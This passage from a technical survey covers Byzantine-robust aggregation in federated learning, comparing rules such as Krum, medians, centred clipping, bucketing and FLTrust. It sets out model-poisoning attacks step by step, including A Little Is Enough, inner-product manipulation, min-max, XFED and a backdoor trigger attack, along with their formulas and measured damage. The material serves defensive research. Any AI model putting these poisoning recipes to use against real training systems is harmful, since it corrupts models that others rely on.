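which falls towards zero with $f/n$, as the lower bound does. For the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, $\kappa$ does not fall towards zero. Suppose that 501 clients send 0, another 500 send 1, and $f=1$. All three rules return 0. If the one Byzantine client is among those sending 0, the honest mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the ratio is 1. The lower bound for these numbers is about 0.001. The attacker did almost nothing here; the error arises because a middle value or a single client's update can be far from the mean. Allouah and colleagues remedy this by mixing neighbouring updates before applying the rule.

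### What is new about Multi-Krum

In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof of $(\alpha,f)$-resilience for the repeated version of Krum and listed the version that scores updates only once as an open problem. Practitioners adopted the latter anyway because it usually outperformed Krum in experiments. In February 2026, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues presented what they call the first proof that this version is robust in their paper *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

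Their measure is a refinement of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. Any number above a valid $\kappa$ is also valid, so a rule has many. They define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest, which is the largest ratio of squared error to variance over all inputs and all sets $S$, and call a rule robust if $\kappa^*$ is finite. For Multi-Krum they prove

$$\kappa^*_m \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(1+\sqrt2)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac{f}{m}\right)^2\right\}.$$

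(The inequality sign in the statement of their Theorem 1 appears to be reversed; the proof gives the upper bound shown here.) The first expression in the braces doesn't depend on $m$ and also applies to Krum, where it improves the earlier constant from 6 to 5.83. The second falls as the server averages more updates. When attackers are very rare, it is smaller than the first once $m$ exceeds about 17% of the number of clients.

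The claim to be first is too strong. Farhadkhani and colleagues had already bounded the same rule in 2022, using the largest distance between honest updates instead of the variance. Their Proposition 6 covers Multi-Krum with the extra neighbour, which is also the version that Bareilles and colleagues study, and gives

$$\lambda = \left(1+\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\right)\min\left\{1,\ \frac{n-m}{n-f}\right\}.$$

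This also gives a bound on $\kappa^*$. The squared distance between two honest updates is at most twice the sum of their squared distances from the honest mean, and therefore at most $2(n-f)$ times the variance, so $\kappa^* \le 2(n-f)\lambda^2$. This bound is finite whenever $f<n/2$, so the 2022 result already implied that Multi-Krum is robust in the 2026 sense.

The new bound doesn't worsen as the system grows. The table gives upper bounds on $\kappa^*$, with $m = n-f$ for Multi-Krum. The row for the 2022 result uses the conversion above.

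| Rule and source of the bound | $n=100$, $f=1$ | $n=100$, $f=10$ | $n=1{,}000$, $f=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Geometric median, Allouah and colleagues | 4.08 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Krum, Bareilles and colleagues | 5.89 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, Bareilles and colleagues | 1.33 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Multi-Krum, converted from Farhadkhani and colleagues | 0.08 | 9.44 | 94.4 |
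| Lower bound for any rule | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

When a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, the converted older bound grows in proportion to the number of clients, while the new bound stays at 2.62. The older bound is tighter when there are few attackers, up to $f=4$ for 100 clients. The new bound is also loose at $f=0$, where Multi-Krum with $m=n$ is the plain mean of honest updates and makes no error, but the bound is still 1.

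Bareilles and colleagues also prove lower bounds specific to each rule, which the 2022 paper did not have. For 100 clients and $f=10$, they place $\kappa^*$ between 1.20 and 6.56 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.62 for Multi-Krum with $m=90$. Both bounds are lower for Multi-Krum, which fits its better experimental results. But the ranges overlap for every $n$ and $f$, because the upper bound for Multi-Krum is always at least $n/(n-2f)$ and the lower bound for Krum is always less than that. The analysis therefore doesn't prove that Multi-Krum has the better worst case. The table also doesn't prove that the trimmed mean beats the geometric median, since the exact coefficients of both are still unknown.

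A simple arrangement of updates gives the lower bound on Multi-Krum's error. Suppose two of ten clients send $-1$, six send 0 and two send 0.99. Multi-Krum with $m=8$ discards the two updates of $-1$ because they are slightly further from their neighbours. It averages the rest and returns about 0.25. If the clients sending 0.99 are the attackers, the server has discarded two honest updates, and the honest mean is $-0.25$. The squared error is then about 1.33 times the honest variance, which is four times the lower bound that applies to every aggregation rule.

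## Attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates

A robust rule's guarantee limits its error to a multiple of the honest variance, which still allows attackers to cause an error of about that size. In the seven-client example, the honest clients sent 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the two attackers were easy to spot because they sent $-10$. If both attackers send 0.55 instead, each one's three nearest neighbours are the other attacker, the honest 0.5 and the honest 0.9, so its Krum score is $0 + 0.0025 + 0.1225 = 0.125$. The previous winner, 1.2, still scores 0.17, and Krum returns 0.55.

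The squared error is now 2.2 times the honest variance, up from 0.43 times when the attackers sent $-10$. Multi-Krum, which had returned the honest mean of 1.0 exactly, now returns 0.76. The trimmed mean gives 0.82 and the median 0.9, much as before. The plain mean gives 0.87, so it now does better than every rule except the median.

An update of 0.55 still moves the model in the right direction, but more slowly. The attacks below do more damage because real models have many parameters and train for many rounds, and because honest updates often differ even in direction.

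### A little is enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, measure the available room in standard deviations. For each parameter $j$, let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. Every attacker sends

$$\Delta_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j.$$

To control the median, the attackers need some honest values to lie further out than their own. With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, they need $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$ such values. Baruch and colleagues assume that honest values follow a normal distribution $\Phi$ and choose the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z) < (n-s)/n$. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, $s$ is 2, the fraction is 0.96 and $z$ is 1.75.

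That figure is slightly optimistic. Only 26 of the clients are honest, so on average only one of them is beyond 1.75 standard deviations. The attackers would have to reduce $z$ to about 1.43 to expect two. The difference matters little, because with one honest client beyond the attackers' value, the median is still halfway between that value and the highest honest value below it.

The attackers don't need to see anyone else's updates or know the aggregation rule. They compute honest updates on the clients they control and estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from those, which works if all clients have similar data. They do have to share these updates with one another.

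Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 clients. On CIFAR-10, about 20% of the clients were attackers and $z$ was 1. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. The attack cut it by a relative 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. With only 5% attackers, accuracy under Krum still fell by a third. Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of clients send a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by 0.36 standard deviations. A server can't safely rely on this, since one attacker could send an enormous update while the others stay hidden.

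Attackers can also plant a backdoor while staying within the spread of honest updates. The attackers trained a model to give their chosen label to images with a bright square in the corner, keeping each parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. With 24% attackers on CIFAR-10, 81% to 95% of images with the square received that label under the three robust rules, compared with 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 52% and 56%, which the server's operator might not recognise as unusually low when training a new model.

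### Why many parameters help the attacker

Suppose a model has $d$ parameters and each honest update has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every one. The typical squared distances are then

$$\text{honest to honest: } 2d\sigma^2, \qquad \text{attacker to honest: } (1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2.$$

If $z$ is below 1, the attackers' updates are closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to one another. Krum selects the update with the closest neighbours, so it is more likely to select an attacker's. The zero distances between the attackers' updates make this more likely still.

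Krum can choose an update near the mean when the model has one parameter, because some honest client usually lands there. With a million parameters, every honest update is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or 1,000 standard deviations, from the mean, and this distance hardly varies between clients, so an attacker can move equally far without standing out. Honest noise is spread over all directions and amounts to only about one standard deviation along any particular one, whereas the attacker can put all 1,000 into a direction of its choice. An evasion attacker has the same $\sqrt{d}$ advantage over random noise when it changes every pixel slightly.

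Attackers can go beyond $z = 1$ because they send identical updates, so the distances between them are zero. For 12 attackers among 51 clients, this calculation gives a limit of about 1.36 against Krum. In Baruch and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, Krum selected the attackers' update even at 1.5, so the independent-noise model may understate the danger.

When a rule treats parameters separately, the attackers can push each parameter towards a different honest client's extreme value, and the result may be further from the honest mean than any single honest update. The bounds on $\lambda$ that Farhadkhani and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median grow with $\sqrt{d}$ until $d$ reaches four times the number of honest clients. Real models have far more parameters than that, so these bounds are at their weakest.

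### Turning the update against the gradient

A bound on the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean gives little protection near a minimum, where the true gradient $g$ can be smaller than the permitted error. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, exploit this to reverse the direction of training. Their attack, inner-product manipulation, tries to make $\langle g, \mathbb{E}[F] \rangle$ negative, where $F$ is the server's aggregate. Every attacker sends

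$$\Delta = -\varepsilon\,\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean of the honest gradients and $\varepsilon$ sets the size.

A large $\varepsilon$ works best against the median. Suppose three honest clients send $-0.1$, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send $-4$ and $-2$. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is $-0.1$. The attackers' values are far outside the honest range, but the median ignores how far and returns the lowest honest value. Xie and colleagues prove that when there is one fewer attacker than honest clients, the attackers can reverse the median's average direction if every entry of $g$ is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$. For 12 attackers among 25 clients, that is about $0.29\sigma$. Training will eventually reach this point as the gradient shrinks.

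Against Krum, the attackers need a small $\varepsilon$ so that their identical updates stay close to a few honest ones. The proof covers the largest number of attackers that Krum allows and assumes that honest gradients are neither too far from their mean nor too close to one another. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it requires more than 20 honest clients, for example 21 honest clients and 18 attackers.

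Both proofs assume that the attackers can see the honest gradients, and the experiments, with 25 clients, used 12 attackers against the median and 11 against Krum. These results show that the distance guarantees leave a gap, but not that a small group of attackers could exploit it.

### Searching for the most harmful update

An attacker can also choose an update by solving an optimisation problem. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) did this for four robust methods and substantially raised the error rates of the resulting models on four datasets. Later papers call this the Fang attack. Its usual form requires the attackers to know which aggregation rule the server uses. The 2019 paper also adapted two defences against data poisoning, one of which worked in some cases.

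The min-max and min-sum attacks, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed in 2021, don't require this. The attackers choose a harmful direction $p$, such as the reverse of the honest mean $\bar x$, and send $\Delta = \bar x + \gamma p$ with the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies a limit on distance. For honest updates $x_i$, the two limits are

$$\text{min-max: } \max_i \|\Delta - x_i\| \le \max_{i,j} \|x_i - x_j\|, \qquad \text{min-sum: } \sum_i \|\Delta - x_i\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|x_i - x_j\|^2.$$

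Min-max keeps the false update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The min-sum condition simplifies to keeping the false update no further from the honest mean than the most distant honest update is. In the seven-client example, both attacks send 0.5 when they push downwards, and Krum returns it with a score of 0.16. If the attackers can't see the honest updates, they use updates computed on their own clients instead.

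*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) compared these attacks on 25 clients with similar data, 9 of them malicious. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%.

| Rule | A little is enough | Inner product | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52.3% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 23.5% |
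| Median | 34.8% | 14.0% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 23.7% | 48.0% | 17.7% | 10.0% |
| Bulyan | 23.7% | 43.8% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| DnC | 57.3% | 51.3% | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| CRAFT | 58.8% | 54.1% | 57.8% | 58.4% |

Bulyan's guarantee covers at most 5 attackers among 25 clients, and this test used more, which favours the attackers. The inner-product attack used $\varepsilon = 10$, which suits an attack on the mean but favours Krum by making the false updates easy to reject. Even so, min-max and min-sum left the median, Krum and Bulyan with less accuracy than plain averaging.

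DnC removes clients whose updates line up with a suspicious common direction, such as a coordinated shift produces, but the server must specify how many attackers to expect. Shome and Eiers' own method, CRAFT, compresses each update and gives less weight to clients whose updates respond unusually. They also tested CRAFT against an attacker who knew about it but could adjust only the scale of the inner-product attack. The history of evasion defences suggests that CRAFT needs a stronger adaptive test before this result can be trusted.

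### An attack without communication

All these attacks normally rely on malicious clients pooling information and sending the same update, or nearly the same one. In April 2026, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, presented what they call the first model-poisoning attack that avoids this. Each malicious client computes the vector $u$ that it would honestly have sent, and shifts it in the opposite direction:

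$$\Delta = u - r\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}.$$

The client estimates a safe value for $r$ from successive global models. For each parameter, it takes the median change between rounds and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much those changes vary. The length of the resulting vector is $r$. The reasoning is that late in training, honest clients differ from one another by about as much as the global model changes from round to round. The attack therefore needs only the client's own data and the models the server sends it.

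When 20% of the 50 clients were attackers, XFED lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 percentage points under the median, 51 under the trimmed mean and 22 under Multi-Krum. At least one older attack did more damage under each of these three rules, although Mouri and colleagues report that XFED outperforms existing attacks in almost all cases. Its clearest advantage was against newer filters such as SignGuard, where it lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 81 points, compared with 25 for the strongest older attack. FLTrust, in which the server compares updates with a gradient from a small trusted dataset, kept the drop in accuracy below 9 points in all eight main settings. Mouri and colleagues object that a server in federated learning shouldn't hold client data, though some servers could collect a small dataset of their own.

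"Non-collusive" here means only that the malicious clients don't communicate during training. They still run the same program towards the same goal, and someone has to install it on a fifth of the clients.

### What a server without memory can't detect

A small bias matters more when attackers repeat it. If a client's noise is independent from round to round with standard deviation $\sigma$, its sum over 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of $100\sigma$. A constant bias of only $0.1\sigma$ adds up to $1{,}000\sigma$ over the same rounds unless the gradient pulls the model back. The rules in the previous section examine each round separately, so they can't use this difference in how noise and bias accumulate.

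In one situation, all clients are honest, and each sends 1 with a probability of one tenth and 0 otherwise, so the right aggregate is 0.1. In another, a tenth of the clients are attackers who always send 1, and the honest clients always send 0, so the right aggregate is 0. In both cases, the server receives a 1 from about a tenth of the clients in any one round. It can distinguish the two situations only by checking whether the same clients send 1 every time.

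Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, turn this idea into a lower bound. It applies to any algorithm whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' identities in each round, which includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of Byzantine clients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of an honest gradient, and $a$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves upwards. With enough clients, there is a problem on which the loss remains above its minimum by at least a constant times

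$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{a},$$

however long training continues. This holds even when all honest clients draw from the same data.

Memory helps only if the server can recognize each client from one round to the next. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different clients can be Byzantine in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. They suggest registering participants in advance. A consortium of hospitals could do that, but a phone that takes part once has no history to compare.

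### Client momentum

The remedy is for each honest client to send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, instead of its latest gradient $g_i^t$:

$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t.$$

A higher $\beta$ gives older gradients more weight. If the noise is independent between rounds, its variance settles at $\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\sigma^2$. This is a nineteenth of the original variance for $\beta = 0.9$ and about a two-hundredth for $\beta = 0.99$, so the standard deviation falls by factors of about 4.4 and 14. The attackers' constant bias doesn't average out. They can still send a value $z$ standard deviations from the mean, but that value is now much closer to the mean.

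Suppose the five honest clients in the example keep their relative positions but use momentum with $\beta = 0.9$. Their values shrink towards 1.0 and become 0.89, 0.98, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.09. If the attackers send 0.55 again, their Krum score is about 0.29, compared with 0.009 for the honest client at 1.05, so Krum rejects them. To stay within the honest range, they would have to send at least 0.89. Momentum narrows the range only because the differences came from random batches, and it doesn't remove lasting differences between clients' data.

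Farhadkhani and colleagues show that raising $\beta$ brings honest clients' updates closer together but moves their average away from the current gradient, because momentum includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. They prove that, with a suitable learning rate and a matching $\beta$, combining momentum with any of six rules, including the trimmed mean, the median and a version of Krum, makes the expected squared gradient as small as desired for any $f < n/2$. The proof assumes that all honest clients draw from the same data. Its bound implies more rounds for rules with weaker guarantees, and for Krum and the medians it worsens as the number of clients grows.

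### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues pair momentum with a new rule that uses the server's memory as well. Centred clipping starts from the previous round's aggregate $v$ and limits how far each client can pull it:

$$v \;\leftarrow\; v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right).$$

An update within distance $\tau$ of $v$ counts in full, and one further away is scaled back to distance $\tau$. No client can therefore move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one step. This method measures distance from $v$, where the server expects the updates to be, rather than from zero as ordinary norm clipping does.

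In the original seven-client example, let the previous aggregate be 1.1 and $\tau$ be 0.5. The honest clients pull by $-0.5$ (clipped from $-0.6$), $-0.2$, $-0.1$, 0.1 and 0.3. Each of the two attackers pulls by $-0.5$ whether it sends $-10$ or 0.55, so the result is 0.9 in both cases. Staying within the honest spread gains the attackers nothing here, because the rule doesn't depend on identifying the honest clients.

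The computation grows only in proportion to the number of clients, and one step was usually enough in the experiments. Let $\rho^2$ bound the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and $\bar x$ be the honest mean. For $\delta \le 0.1$, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after $l$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l - \bar x\|^2 \le 3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l\; \mathbb{E}\|v_0 - \bar x\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2.$$

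The second term has the best possible dependence on $\delta$ and $\rho$, but its constant is large. When a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, it allows an error of $20\rho$, and the first term shrinks by only 3% per step. The researchers say they did not try to optimise the constants. The theorem also doesn't cover the seven-client example, in which 29% of the clients are attackers.

Combining centred clipping with momentum gives a stronger result, because momentum makes $\rho$ shrink as training is planned for more rounds. Ignoring constants, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most

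$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)},$$

which approaches zero as $T$ grows. For 100 clients, having a tenth of them Byzantine increases the number of rounds needed for the same bound by a factor of 11.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. They used 11 attackers for inner-product manipulation and 5 for the other attacks. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all cases, and under the two small-deviation attacks its accuracy was close to that of training without attackers.

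Farhadkhani and colleagues repeated such tests with more rules and five runs of each experiment. Without momentum, "A little is enough" still badly damaged training under rules that are resilient according to their theory. With momentum of $\beta = 0.99$, the same rules came close to the accuracy of training without attackers under all four attacks tested. A rule that simply discards the longest updates performed equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

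At $\beta = 0.99$, centred clipping withstood the "A little is enough" attack but failed badly against label flipping, a crude one in which malicious clients train on wrong labels. It could perform well at $\beta = 0.9$. Farhadkhani and colleagues also object that choosing $\tau$ requires knowing the variance of honest gradients in advance, which a server can't measure reliably when some of the gradients it receives are false.

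## Honest clients with different data, and what robustness costs

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together. In one round, nine of them send 0 for some parameter, and the tenth, which treats patients with a rare disease, sends 10. The mean is 1, but the median, Krum, and a trimmed mean that cuts one value from each end all give 0. The right answer is 1 if the tenth hospital is honest and 0 if it is an attacker, but the server receives the same ten numbers in both cases. If the hospital is honest, the robust rules have discarded the only data on the disease. Momentum doesn't help when the difference lasts from round to round.

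### An error that no rule can remove

The standard measure of such differences is gradient dissimilarity. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be client $i$'s average loss on its whole dataset, $H$ the set of honest clients and $\mathcal{L}_H$ the average of their losses. The dissimilarity is at most $G^2$ if, for every setting $\theta$ of the parameters,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2.$$

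This is the variance of the honest clients' full gradients, so it excludes noise from random batches. For the numbers above, with all ten hospitals honest, the variance is $(9\times 1^2 + 9^2)/10 = 9$.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) derives a limit on every training algorithm from the fact that the same updates can come from an honest client with unusual data or from an attacker. Suppose nine hospitals have the loss $\theta^2/2$ and the tenth has the loss $\theta^2/2 - 10\theta$. At $\theta = 0$, a step against the gradient is 0 for the nine and 10 for the tenth. If all ten are honest, their average loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. If the tenth is an attacker imitating a hospital with that loss, the honest average is $\theta^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$. The algorithm receives the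 same updates in both cases, so it has to return the same model. The best compromise is $\theta = 0.5$, where the squared gradient of the honest average loss is 0.25 in both cases.

The same argument supplies a constant for the unavoidable error mentioned earlier. If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients may be Byzantine, the guarantee on the squared gradient can't go below

$$\frac{\delta G^2}{4}.$$

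With $\delta = 0.1$ and $G^2 = 10$, just above the hospitals' actual variance, this gives the 0.25. Longer training doesn't lower it. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi et al., 2025) also bounds the number of gradient evaluations that training needs, and gives methods that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors. Better methods can therefore reach the floor sooner but can't get below it.

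The error floor disappears if honest clients' gradients come to agree as training proceeds. A model with enough parameters might fit every hospital's data perfectly, in which case all the honest gradients vanish at the same point and a false update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues express this by replacing $G^2$ with $B^2\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2$, and prove that the error then goes to zero if $B$ is small enough. With a tenth of the clients Byzantine, and the smallest constant their proof gives for a rule based on the geometric median, $B$ can be at most about 0.1. Honest gradients may then typically differ from their mean by only a tenth of its length, whereas the hospitals' gradients differ by three times its length. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, but the theorem does not cover a case like this one.

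### Failures without attackers

Robust rules can do badly even when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest clients, on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum and both kinds of median fell below 90%. The models trained with these robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits, so the test images must have been similarly imbalanced for them to score as well as they did. The clients' updates differed because their data differed, so larger batches, which reduce only sampling noise, would not have helped.

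An attacker can exploit differences between honest clients' data without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, every malicious client copies the update of the same honest client in every round. The server can't reject the copies without also rejecting the original, so that client's data count several times. With 5 attackers among 25 clients holding different digits, accuracy fell to 37% under Krum, compared with 93% under plain averaging. When the clients had similar data, the attack did little harm under any aggregation rule.

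These differences make older attacks more effective too. According to *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, once the attacker adjusts "A little is enough" and inner-product manipulation to the larger variance among honest updates, they often do more damage than min-max and min-sum.

### Averaging before filtering

Bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, makes the updates more alike before the robust rule sees them. In each round, the server

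1. shuffles the $n$ updates at random,
2. divides them into buckets of $s$ updates each,
3. averages each bucket, and
4. applies an ordinary robust rule to the averages.

In the earlier case, 501 clients send 0 and 500 send 1, so the median is 0 although the mean is about 0.5. If the server pairs the updates at random and averages each pair, about a quarter of the averages are 0, half are 0.5 and a quarter are 1, so their median is 0.5.

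Averaging updates in buckets of $s$ reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$. But one attacker contaminates a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can also grow by a factor of $s$. If a rule can withstand just under half the clients being malicious, averaging in pairs lowers that limit to just under a quarter, as Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. Karimireddy and colleagues make the buckets as large as the rule can tolerate, which requires an estimate of $\delta$, the share of attackers. They prove that the squared error of Krum or the geometric median is then at most a constant times $\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between honest updates. The error therefore shrinks with $\delta$, as the floor does.

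In the tests, the server used pairs. The figures are percentages of test digits classified correctly. The first two columns come from imbalanced data and the last two from balanced data, so the two halves of the table aren't comparable.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
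| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centred clipping hardly needs this help, because it shortens distant updates instead of discarding them. Wang and colleagues object that it is biased, since attackers who all push in the same direction still shift the result. Their formula gives a squared error of $f/(n-2f)$ times the honest variance in that case. This factor is the smallest $\kappa$ that any rule can have, so even the best possible rule would do at least as badly on some other set of updates. Their alternative ignores every update beyond a threshold, which they set using the variance of the honest updates. For the ten hospitals, that variance is 9 if the tenth is honest and 0 if it isn't, and the ten numbers alone aren't enough to determine which.

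Allouah and colleagues object to bucketing's shuffle, because the protection in any one round depends on luck. Their method, nearest-neighbour mixing, has no random step. The server replaces each update $x_i$ with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j},$$

where $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $x_i$. It then applies a robust rule to $y_1,\dots,y_n$. With 501 zeros, 500 ones and $f=1$, each zero becomes 0.499 and each one becomes 0.5, so every rule gives nearly the right answer. Finding the neighbours takes time proportional to $dn^2$, like Krum.

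They prove that mixing turns a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ into one with coefficient

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For Krum with 100 clients, this lowers the bound from 5.89 to 0.56 when there is one attacker, but raises it slightly, from 6.56 to 6.72, when there are ten. The formula never improves on the original bound once attackers make up a ninth of the clients.

In practice, mixing helped well beyond that point. Allouah and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, divided very unevenly among 17 clients, 4 of them malicious. They ran five attacks against each combination, and the table gives the lowest accuracy across the five, in percent. With plain averaging and no attackers, accuracy was 98.0%.

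| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These are the highest accuracies reached at any time during training, so they overstate every method's performance. With the geometric median, bucketing did better than mixing under three of the five attacks, but its accuracy fell below 45% under the other two. The gain for the trimmed mean is also larger than expected from theory, since its coefficient already falls with $f/n$ without mixing.

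With either method, the tenth hospital still has no effect on the result if the server then takes a median. Averaging random pairs gives 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and mixing gives nine zeros and one value of 1.11, so the median is 0 in both cases. Averaging first helps when many clients differ from one another, but it doesn't help a single client that differs from all the rest.

### Trusted data at the server

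To tell the two cases apart, the server needs information that doesn't come from the clients. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it in every round to obtain an update $\Delta_0$ of its own. It gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales all updates to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them in proportion to their scores:

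$$F = \frac{\sum_k s_k \,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}, \qquad s_k = \max\!\left(0, \frac{\Delta_k\cdot\Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right).$$

A client gains no extra influence by sending an update of very large magnitude, and an update that points away from the server's gets zero weight. The defense also doesn't require malicious clients to be fewer than half of the total. In tests on six datasets with a large fraction of malicious clients, *FLTrust* reports models as good as those from plain averaging without attacks, even under adaptive attacks.

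This works only as well as the root dataset represents the clients. Suppose the nine ordinary hospitals send updates in one direction and the tenth sends one at right angles to theirs. If the root dataset contains only ordinary patients, the tenth hospital's score is zero. Even if a tenth of the patients in the root dataset have the rare disease, the server's own update still points mostly in the ordinary direction, say 0.9 in that direction and 0.1 in the tenth hospital's. The scores are then 0.99 for each ordinary hospital and 0.11 for the tenth, which receives about 1.2% of the total weight instead of 10%.

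A suitable dataset may also be impossible to collect. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, note that representative samples may closely resemble the clients' own data, which raises the privacy problem that federated learning was meant to avoid. A consortium of hospitals might still agree to share a few hundred records with patients' consent, though rare cases are the hardest to find and anonymise.

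### Choosing how many attackers to expect

Most robust rules need a guess $\hat f$ at the number of Byzantine clients, and a cautious operator will guess high. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that, when nobody attacks, the worst-case error grows with the number of attackers the rule can tolerate.

The reason is the arrangement of zeros and ones that gave the earlier lower bound on $\kappa$, now with $\hat f$ clients sending 1, so that the rule again has to return 0. If those clients are honest and $f$ of the clients sending 0 are malicious, the honest mean is $\hat f/(n-f)$, and the squared error divided by the honest variance is

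$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

With no attackers, this coefficient becomes $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$. For ten hospitals and $\hat f = 1$, it is 1/9. Multiplying by the variance of 9 gives a bound of 1, which equals the squared error when the server returns 0 instead of 1. The trimmed mean's squared error never exceeds this bound when nobody attacks. The geometric median takes no $\hat f$ and always tolerates nearly half the clients being malicious, and its coefficient without attackers is 1.

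Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to any $f$ up to $\hat f$. They show that Krum combined with mixing achieves the same fraction, up to a factor of 84, and that the fraction multiplied by $G^2$ also governs how close training can get to a minimum. Guessing an $\hat f$ below $f$ is worse, because training can then diverge.

They tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and either no attackers or four that sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent when the clients' data was very different and when it was similar.

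| Guess $\hat f$ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four attackers and very different data across clients, guessing one attacker too few lowered accuracy by 43 points, while guessing three too many lowered it by 11. It is therefore safer to guess high, but how high depends on the data. Suppose an operator has to choose between guesses of 0 and 4 and expects either no attackers or exactly four. A guess of 4 gives better average accuracy once the chance of an attack exceeds about 3% if the clients' data are similar, or about 28% if they are very different.

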